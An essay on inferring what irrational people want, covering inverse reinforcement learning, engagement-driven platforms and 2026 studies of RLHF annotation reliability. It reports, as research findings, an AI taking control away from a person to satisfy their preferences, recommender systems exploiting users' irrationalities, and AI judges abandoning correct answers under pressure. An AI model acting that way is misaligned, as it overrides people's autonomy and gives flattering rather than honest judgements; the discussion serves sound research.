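Doubts about a particular choice are more informative than doubts about one's decision-making in general. People who were less sure which face they preferred were less likely to object when someone swapped their chosen face for another. If a woman looking for a flat tells a friend "I'm hopeless at decisions", the friend learns little about whether she prefers flat A to flat B. If she says "I'm not sure about A and B, but I'd hate to live in C", the friend has good reason to ask her again about A and B, and to leave C off the list.

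## Inferring what irrational people want from what they do and say

A friend can ask the woman looking for a flat what she meant about A and B, but software that learns people's preferences often has only a record of what they did. Social networks, for example, choose which posts to show people partly based on what they clicked on before. In a general version of this, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function is a set of numbers for how much the person wants to do each thing in each situation.

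A program that infers people's preferences from what they do and say needs an assumption about how well people act on those preferences. Programmers usually assume that people do what best satisfies their own preferences, apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Random mistakes wouldn't explain smoking every day, so a program that made the usual assumption would conclude that this person values smoking more than quitting. That conclusion could be wrong even if the program correctly predicted every cigarette the person smoked.

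The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong, wrote that a program could not learn people's biases from the same data as their wants "without more assumptions."

### Three explanations of an ice cream

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward is what the person wants. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The program observes only the result:

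planner(reward) = behaviour

Different pairs can give the same result, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12. Suppose that whenever Ash passes the ice cream shop, Ash eats an ice cream and then says "I didn't really want that." At least three pairs fit this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for saying "I didn't really want that" |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 1 |
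| Anti-rational: does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | −1 |
| Indifferent: eats and then complains, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Walking past the shop and keeping quiet have a reward of 0 in every row. In the first row, Ash wants the ice cream and also likes saying the sentence. In the second, Ash wants to avoid both and always does the opposite. In the third, Ash wants nothing and acts mechanically. Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, in which Ash felt tempted, gave in and meant the complaint. It also fits the behaviour, but no better than the other three.

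Watching Ash for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has a complete record of what Ash would do in every possible situation. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward, since a planner can output the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Ash's behaviour is therefore consistent with caring only about postage stamps. Acting on a best guess would be a serious risk, because whatever the program did for Ash, there would be some reward for which it fell short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

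### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. This ought to count against an Ash who does everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea by measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out Ash's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. So a description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
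2. Given a description of the behaviour, each pair in the table needs only a few more lines. For the rational pair, these are "the reward is 1 for whatever Ash does and 0 for anything else" and "do whatever has the highest reward".
3. So all three pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The fourth explanation is probably much longer, because it would have to specify how strongly ice cream tempts Ash and how this changes with hunger, company and the distance to the shop. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about the irrelevant numbers that affect what people will pay for things. A full description of this effect would have to say how strong it is for wine and for chocolate, and for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is always longer.

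Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the sensible explanation from its negated version. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives an Ash who wants the opposite of what we think and pursues it backwards, and this explanation is almost as short as the sensible one.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. But they would have to know the right explanation before designing the language.

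The theorem doesn't show that Ash has no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who can call or fold. She might want to win money, and call because her cards are strong. Or she might want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that his cards are even better. She makes the same move in both cases, but by different calculations. Someone who could follow her calculation and knew what each part of it stood for could tell what she wanted. Working out what the parts stand for is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program. The player herself may simply know what she wants, and could tell us.

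### Speech is also behaviour

In the table, what Ash said counts as one more thing that Ash does, so a program can learn about Ash's preferences from it only by assuming that such statements usually reflect them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and the program can't derive it from observation alone.

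Stuart Armstrong examines one such assumption in the 2017 blog post *Normative assumptions: regret*. In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Unless we assume something about speech, we can't rule out that they just enjoy saying one thing after getting a sword and another after getting a phone. If we assume that people's regrets are accurate, we can infer that this person would rather have the sword.

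The person could still be anti-rational. They might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at the lie every time. Armstrong suggests also watching what the person does to get a sword. If they repeatedly try to get one and then say they wanted it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational in both what they do and what they say. So simplicity can help once the program has an assumption about speech to start from.

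However, regrets aren't always accurate. Armstrong asks whether the person is speaking in private, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. If the assumption holds only in some contexts, the program needs a description of those contexts, which may be as complicated as the biases it was meant to identify. One of his readers imagined someone who regrets every choice they make, whose regrets would be no evidence of which option they preferred.

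Ash's complaint needs interpreting even if it is sincere. Taken literally, "I didn't really want that" is false, since Ash did want the ice cream at the shop door. Ash probably means that it would have been better, all things considered, to walk past. A program that interpreted the words literally would remove ice cream from the list of things Ash wants, which would make it hard to explain why Ash keeps going in. The program would do better to treat the complaint as evidence of what Ash prefers overall, and perhaps only of what Ash prefers overall after finishing the ice cream.

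Armstrong considers normative assumptions part of the definition of what a person wants, because observation can't establish them. This seems wrong for assumptions about speech. If people's regrets were accurate by definition, the trainee solicitor could never sincerely regret missing a promotion that she didn't want. More plausibly, regrets are evidence, which other evidence can outweigh.

### Relying on other people's judgement

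People constantly infer each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong observes that almost everyone thinks a person who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He suggests that people agree because they have similar mental machinery and use it to understand both themselves and others. He therefore proposes another normative assumption, that one human's view of what another wants, and of how rational they are, is informative. This assumption would count heavily against all three rows of the table, since hardly anyone who met Ash would believe them.

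Shared judgement also helps people decide what counts as a bias. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong compares three situations in which someone offers more or less for the same product:

- They have just heard a high or a low random number.
- The seller has just complimented or insulted them.
- The seller has complimented or insulted them, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

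He calls the first difference a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. The behaviour is the same each time. We judge it differently because we think public insults are relevant to what people care about and random numbers aren't. On this view, much of what we mean by rationality is a theory about which things shouldn't matter.

One reader applied this to money pumps. Someone who keeps paying to cycle through the same options might simply enjoy switching, and the flat hunter might have spent her £30 on that enjoyment. We assume she didn't because we know what people usually care about in a flat, which we couldn't learn from her payments alone.

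The proposal looks circular, as Armstrong himself points out, because the program relies on some human statements to judge which of people's statements about themselves to trust. Researchers could train a program on a database of lies and half-truths, but the people labelling them would have biases too. He would prefer researchers to first identify the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, train an AI to recognise these, and only then let it interpret people's answers. He admits that this still relies on human answers, but thinks it would be more stable than letting the AI find its own categories.

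Observers may be able to get around the circle because different people make different mistakes. A court with only testimony can still catch one lying witness by listening to others. In the same way, Ash's friends might notice that Ash regrets ice cream only when Bryce is there.

Training a program on people's judgements of what is irrational doesn't work for mistakes that people share. Huck's neighbours would have agreed with him that protecting Jim was a weakness, so a program trained on their judgements would have treated his sympathy as a bias to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that people may change theirs after reading an argument, so they don't think a program can simply adopt a person's view of their own irrationality.

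### Allowing for temptation

Evans and colleagues built a program that takes temptation and false beliefs into account. In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

The program considers many possible versions of each person. They differ in how much they like each place, which places they think are open, how strongly they favour the present, whether they foresee this, and how randomly they act. For each version, the program multiplies two numbers:

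plausibility after seeing the route ∝ probability of the route for this version × plausibility beforehand

One explanation that fits Alice's behavior well is that she prefers the café but is present-biased and doesn't expect to give in to the doughnuts. She can't prefer the café by much, or she would have walked past them. Beth may have foreseen the temptation and avoided it. But if her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been hoping for noodles and settled for the café.

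To test whether people reason similarly, Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants earlier trips suggesting that Alice or Beth preferred the café, then one of these routes. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation for Alice's route, and about avoiding it for Beth's. Other participants, who didn't see the earlier trips, wrote their own explanations. They had the same top three kinds of explanation as the program, and both favoured false beliefs, or liking one branch more than the other, over temptation.

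The final experiment is less convincing. The program was given three trips by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and it inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A program that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as random. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority who agree with the program, but 27 of 50 people could easily have picked the café by guessing. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a probability and the other is a share of people.

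This program can draw conclusions only because its designers built in normative assumptions. They left out the possibility that Alice tries to get the opposite of what she wants, and they treated what she would choose without any bias towards the present as her true preference. Evans and colleagues checked these assumptions against human judgement, so mistakes that people share could pass unnoticed. They say developing a different standard is a priority for future work.

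### When more engagement means less satisfaction

Platforms that infer what users want from their behaviour can serve them badly even when trying to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves the chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

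In their model, a user has two parts. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 plans ahead. Suppose Omar has swapped his game for short videos. If a video appeals to his system 1, he goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to carry on. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what Omar would get from spending the same time on something else.
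- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the chance that a video hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

On average, if he opens the app at all:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos that Omar's system 2 wants to watch. The second part covers the videos he watches only because system 1 keeps going, each of which lowers his satisfaction by W. System 2 can foresee this, so Omar doesn't open the app if his satisfaction would be negative.

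Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that Omar wants to watch five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

A platform that wanted Omar to watch as much as possible would choose 5/6. He would watch ten videos and be no better off than if he had done something else. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. If the platform goes any further, one of its most engaged users suddenly quits.

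Now suppose the platform makes videos that hold system 2's interest for longer, raising q to 0.9, and none of them hook system 1. Omar again watches ten videos, but this time his satisfaction is 10. A platform that measures only how much he watches can't tell the two situations apart.

Learning about people's weaknesses won't help them if the system is built only to make them watch more. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picked one of 1,000 videos each day and tried to make the user finish it. With information about both the user's preferences and their irrationalities, the system got users to finish about 77% of the videos. But their average score was −2.4, where 0 means they would have been just as well off doing something else. When another system picked the video each user would like best, users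 finished about 46% of the videos, but their average score was +3. The size of the gap depends on the set-up, which assumes that tricks such as cliffhangers make people watch without giving them any pleasure.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform could learn a lot by asking Omar how many videos he had wanted to watch. If he watched ten and says five, then p/(1 − p) equals the five extra videos, so p is 5/6. If he says ten, p is 0. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement and satisfaction rise together. Where they do, the platform can rely more on clicks. They also warn against simply trying to minimise unwanted viewing, because it is already zero for people who never use the app.

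Some behaviour can provide similar clues. If people often leave when the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. But this inference depends on accepting the model's stipulation that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Omar might answer five on a survey because it sounds respectable, so surveys don't avoid the problem either.

### What a report of irrationality adds

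Reports can help distinguish between people who make the same choices. Frankfurt's unwilling addict and a wanton might take the same drug on the same days, but only the addict would say that he wants to act on his desire to abstain. A report can also show which part of a conflict someone would change, as when the flat hunter may be able to say which of her three choices she would revise.

A program shouldn't give equal weight to every part of such a report. Huck was right about what he wanted but wrong to regret it, so a program that accepted everything he said would learn to ignore what he wanted. If it used only his choices, it wouldn't learn that he was torn.

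Behaviour can support a person's report but can't replace it. If Omar says he watches too much and also pays for a limit or leaves his phone in another room, his complaint is more credible.

Even an accurate report doesn't give anyone permission to intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI trying to satisfy an irrational person's preferences could often do better, by its own measure, by taking control away from them. Their formal model can't yet represent a person's interest in running their own life. Ash may regret the ice cream and still object to a phone that hides the shop from the map. A program could ask Ash before changing the map, since wanting help to resist is a separate preference.

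## How reliable stated preferences are in training and instructing AI

Asking Ash helps only if the answer is a good guide to what Ash wants. AI developers depend on answers like this on a large scale. They train chatbots on people's judgements of what the chatbots write, and users then instruct the trained chatbots in their own words. Three papers from 2026 tested how much these judgements and instructions reveal about what people prefer.

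### From a click to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method of training language models on people's judgements. It has three stages:

1. People called annotators see a request with two answers and pick the better answer. Some projects ask them to score answers instead.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers annotators will pick. It gives every answer a score.
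3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Most reward models use a formula called Bradley–Terry:

chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. In training, developers change the scores to make the annotators' actual picks as likely as possible, so each pick of B raises B's score relative to A's.

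The formula allows for mistakes but treats them as random scatter around a fixed difference in quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that developers who collect only one judgement per pair also assume that the judge, the wording of the question and the context make no difference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF assumes that annotators have a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgments of annotators who disagree recovers the truth. They accept that these assumptions are often reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but are more doubtful about questions such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

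Annotators can judge which answer is better without looking inward, because the question is about the answers. They use something like the method that Moran and Byrne describe for finding out what one wants, and it has the same weakness here as it had for Omar. An annotator might enjoy an answer that flatters her but think a blunter one is more useful. Clicking the blunt answer would report her judgement and clicking the flattering one would report a want she disapproves of, but the reward model gets the same kind of data either way.

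### Describing a preference or showing it

RLHF collects choices, but someone instructing an AI assistant has to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two ways of conveying preferences in an online experiment with 267 American adults.

The subjects first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, with their own choices still available as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's instructions. Each copy then chose for that person in the new problems.

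The copy given a person's earlier choices matched 74% of their new ones, and the copy given the instructions matched 71%. A copy given no information about the person matched 65%, so both sources helped, but not by much. Two earlier choices were enough to do as well as the instructions, provided they didn't come from the easiest problems.

Ellis and Huang think the subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write a description of each person from that person's 13 choices. Another copy of Claude that saw only this description matched 73% of the new choices, so words can convey almost as much as the choices do. But Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239, so some subjects may have known more than they took the time to write down.

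Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who often chose as Savage did when Allais first questioned him. Each person had four opportunities to show this kind of pattern. For people who never did, the two copies were about equally accurate. Each pattern a person showed lowered the accuracy of the copy with the instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and of the copy with the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

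The subjects also had to decide whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the source that worked better for them, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because the better source was hard to predict. The average difference between the copies was less than half a question out of 13, so luck must often have decided which did better. A subject could also know their own preferences well without knowing how an AI would interpret their description.

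Ellis and Huang treated people's later choices as the truth about their preferences, so their study doesn't show that choices are generally a better guide than words. Suppose Omar instructs his phone to stop him playing after midnight, and then plays until three. By this measure, his earlier late nights would be a good guide to his preference and his instruction would be a bad one. But the instruction may describe his overall preference perfectly. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what someone truly prefers when their words and choices conflict, for example because of present bias.

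This could matter even for lotteries. The subjects' bonuses could depend on what the agent chose for them, so they had reason to describe how they wanted it to choose, which may differ from how they choose themselves. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted a rule and then broke it. Someone who does this might write the rule into their instructions to an AI, which would then fail to predict the choices that break it. That might explain part of the gap among people with Allais-type patterns, though we can't tell from the experiment how much.

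AI models can differ in how often they follow a person's instructions over their past choices. Ellis and Huang looked at problems where the two led to different predictions. Given both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Someone who gave both models the same instructions and history could therefore get different decisions from them.

### Swapped judgements

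Wu tested whether annotators keep track of their judgements, using the choice blindness method that Johansson and Hall had used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a well-known RLHF dataset, as in an ordinary annotation task. After some of the comparisons, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

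The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. One participant had picked an answer explaining that people came to associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

But 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others described the swapping only in a questionnaire at the end. Grassi and colleagues also found that some people noticed swapped photographs without objecting.

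Wu also used language models, with some checking by hand, to work out which answer each explanation was about:

| What the explanation matched | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

The largest group of explanations was too vague to be informative. But in more than a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice while looking at a different answer. One praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original answer contained. These participants seem to have had reasons for their first judgement and remembered them, even though they didn't report the swap.

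A missed swap therefore shows that the person accepted a false record of their first judgement, not that the judgement was arbitrary. Even someone who praises the rejected answer may have had a real preference for the other one, since the worse of two answers can still have merits. To find out whether the judgements were arbitrary, a researcher would need to show people the same pair again and see if they chose the same answer. Wu leaves this to future work.

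Wu argues that it makes no difference to RLHF whether people fail to notice a swap or notice and keep quiet, because the data are equally wrong either way. This is true when somebody has swapped the answers, but in ordinary annotation nobody does, and developers receive the choice the person clicked on. The experiment also differed from much professional annotation, where both answers often stay on the screen and nobody asks for an explanation. So the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels in RLHF datasets are wrong.

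There is reason to doubt any check that relies on annotators to confirm their past labels, because they might defend wrong labels shown to them as their own. Datasets do sometimes contain labels that nobody intended. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that took months to find. Correcting it changed which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples.

### How much bad labels matter

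Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in the dataset and trained two small reward models on the altered data to test the effect of unreliable labels. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting the remaining test labels fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved with only about 16% of labels reversed. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice how much the gap had narrowed.

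Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and let the smaller reward model pick the best. When half of the training labels had been reversed, making them as uninformative as coin tosses, the reward model's picks were no better than random ones. Yet it still scored its picks higher when it had more answers to choose from.

Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart did much less damage. Annotators are presumably also least likely to have a settled preference when the scores are close.

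We can't directly infer a number of unreliable annotators from these results. Someone with no preference who picks at random will agree with other people about half the time. So if a third of labels came from people guessing, only about a sixth of all labels would be reversed. Wu's larger model also tolerated more reversed labels than the smaller one, and developers use even larger reward models.

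### When the same person gives different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for evidence that annotators' preferences were unstable. In PRISM, people had scored AI replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people had scored how harmful requests were. Both used scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted scores that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

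By this measure, 36% of the comparisons in PluriHarms were inconsistent. But that figure covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other, so people should have scored the two differently. The rate for PRISM is less clear, because the paper gives 20% in one place and about 55% in another, based on very different numbers of comparisons.

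The fairest test uses the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing, which is hard to defend. But another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and only one version said "without exploiting them". A careful person might think this made a difference.

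Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter, and a measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing question or a lapse of attention. The other two types are constructed preferences and genuine ones, which may still be unsettled. They applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored exactly the same reply differently on different occasions:

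| Type | Example of a reply | Scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly response to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral response to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

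Ghafouri and colleagues picked these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show how common each type is in the whole dataset. The types are also interpretations. They classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about that kind of reply, so it's not very surprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category.

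A rating form can hide what a person knows about their own preferences. Someone who scores the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may know that they don't care about it, but they can only answer by moving a slider. Their scores then look like evidence that they don't know what they prefer.

### One verdict in five

The most striking claim in Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped the requests in PluriHarms by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

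inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same person's scores were grouped at random

A person whose scores for a theme are close together gets a low ratio. They may have a firm view about the theme, or they may not distinguish mild requests from serious ones. Someone who gives 20 to a story about children teasing a cat and 95 to a graphic story about torturing one would get a higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to both, and might well be the more careful judge.

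The researchers then simulated majority votes among five annotators at a time. When they drew votes only from the more consistent half of the annotators instead of from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. They don't show how they calculated 18.6% from these counts. Removing half of the annotators is also a drastic step, and a verdict based on only five votes can easily change.

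The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just noise, because it goes with more lenient judgements. If so, a developer who removed the inconsistent annotators would get a stricter AI model. That model wouldn't necessarily be better, since someone can be torn about what counts as harmful because they see more sides to it. The researchers say they don't know whether such filtering improves reward models.

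### Is it only noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues think that better statistics, which a defender of RLHF might propose, would solve only some of these problems. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can treat that as a weak preference for A. They agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, but think it goes wrong when the person has no preference or when a change of wording changes the answer, because the model would learn to respond to the wording.

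The annotators may have been bored or careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording. But people can pass an attention check and still score a greeting without thinking. If carelessness were the cause, the inconsistencies would matter less to a theory of self-knowledge, because a person who wasn't paying attention may have a preference and know it, but not have consulted it.

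Others may doubt that the problem matters much in practice, since chatbots trained in this way are useful. The researchers concede that nobody has established how common these failures are or how much they harm the finished models. Their case on cost is stronger, because although full checks would be expensive, repeating even a few questions would provide some information.

Developers may also come to rely less on human judgements by training models on tasks with checkable answers or using AI models as judges. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that human preferences still matter in safety training and evaluation, and that developers validate AI judges by comparing them with people. AI judges also have weaknesses. Wu tested fifteen language models, none among the strongest available now. When the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to a model, most models nearly always corrected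 the mistake. But when the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, a typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

### Asking again in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions to see whether people give the same answers. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember what they said. If five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Developers can also reword some questions without changing their meaning, for example by asking one group whether a response is helpful and another whether it assists the user effectively. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not work, because it adds a new standard.

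Developers could then exclude the answers of people who contradict themselves, or give those answers less weight in training. They could also rewrite the questions that people answer inconsistently.

This remedy assumes that a genuine preference is stable and will appear across different ways of asking. It requires little self-knowledge, because the developers look for a pattern in the answers and never have to ask whether the person has a view. Katherine, in Lawlor's account, similarly learns what she wants partly by noticing which thoughts keep coming back, but she notices the pattern herself, while here the developers do.

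But consistent answers don't always reveal what someone prefers. The student who always chose the safe bet but always priced the long shot higher would have passed any test that only repeated the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one annotator may always interpret "helpful" as "informative" while another always interprets it as "comforting", so each is consistent but they are answering different questions. The researchers recommend interviewing annotators to find such differences. Conversely, someone may fail the test because they have thought about the matter since last week and changed their mind.

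### Letting annotators say they are unsure

Annotators could tell developers when they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", and not penalising people for using them. Survey researchers have long known that answers change a lot when people can say "I don't know".

Developers would have to distinguish two reasons why an annotator might not choose between two answers. If the annotator considers them equally good, the reward model should learn to give them equal scores. An annotator who can't compare them is torn rather than indifferent, so equal scores would misrepresent their view. In RLHF experiments, researchers sometimes use the first kind of response and throw away the second.

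An "unsure" button requires more self-knowledge than repeated questions do, because people have to be able to tell when they lack a preference. The choice blindness experiments and Enke and Graeber's work on doubt suggest that they sometimes can. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt just as strongly about the preferences they later reversed as about the others. The button would probably identify someone who doesn't care about a greeting, but miss many people who confidently make up a preference on the spot.

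It would also let annotators express only one kind of doubt. An annotator who enjoys the flattering answer but thinks the blunt one is better is sure of both, and could say so if the form let her. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of one overall verdict. A developer could go further and ask which answer she enjoyed more and which she would want an assistant to give her. Those questions would treat her as knowing both what she wants and what she thinks is better, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, and the developer would decide which to train on.

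### Teaching people to fit the formula

If people don't form their judgements in the way a reward model assumes, developers can change the model or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They say they want to change how people turn what they care about into a judgement, without changing what they care about.

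Their subjects watched a vehicle move around a grid. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Subjects compared two short stretches of a journey, and there was more than one sensible way to do this. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal:

| | Points on this stretch | Moves left to the goal | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves away from the goal, collecting one coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | 9 | −2 + 50 − 9 = 39 |
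| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | 3 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |

Someone who counts only the points on the stretch will prefer the detour, while someone who asks which is the better decision will prefer the direct route. Many RLHF programs are built on the assumption that people count only the points, so they will misinterpret sensible answers from people who judge the decision instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people's judgements towards whichever method they wanted, either by showing people the relevant totals or by teaching them to calculate the totals themselves. They had less success when people learned a method on one game and then judged another. People applied what they had learned about counting points to the new game, but not what they had learned about good decisions, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

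The researchers also tried changing only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people somewhat more likely to count points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one method significantly encouraged a different one. Each group that received training or a new question had only nine or ten people, so these results are tentative.

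This remedy assumes that people have fixed underlying values, know them, and can apply a rule to them. That was true in the experiment because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught everyone what coins and moves were worth. An annotator who has to judge whether an answer about a family quarrel is harmful has not been taught any such values. If her preference takes shape as she thinks about the question, training her to think about it differently may change the preference itself. The interview that moved MacCrimmon's business people towards expected utility theory may likewise have changed their preferences.

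Developers influence people even when they leave the question unchanged, because "Which do you prefer?" also encourages some ways of thinking over others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues at least make this influence deliberate and measure it. Their method seems most suitable where everyone agrees on what matters and people only need help adding it up.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

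A more radical response is to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. According to Wu, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preference-based alignment is itself inadequate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), by Kanwal and Tran, still gives preferences a role but argues that developers should govern how AI systems change them.

Kanwal and Tran think people have several layers of preference, from momentary urges through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. All of these change over time, partly through using technology. An AI system that tries to satisfy people's preferences therefore also helps produce them, and it could succeed by making people want whatever it already provides.

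Other researchers have tried to handle this by choosing whose standpoint counts. Kanwal and Tran report that Carroll and colleagues showed that existing training methods favour a person's preferences at different times. Recommendation systems favour what the person wants now, and RLHF favours how they judge an interaction afterwards. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this rule would often do nothing.

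They propose instead that a system should try to improve people's well-being within certain limits. One limit is on how much conflict it creates between a person's layers of preference:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ the permitted amount

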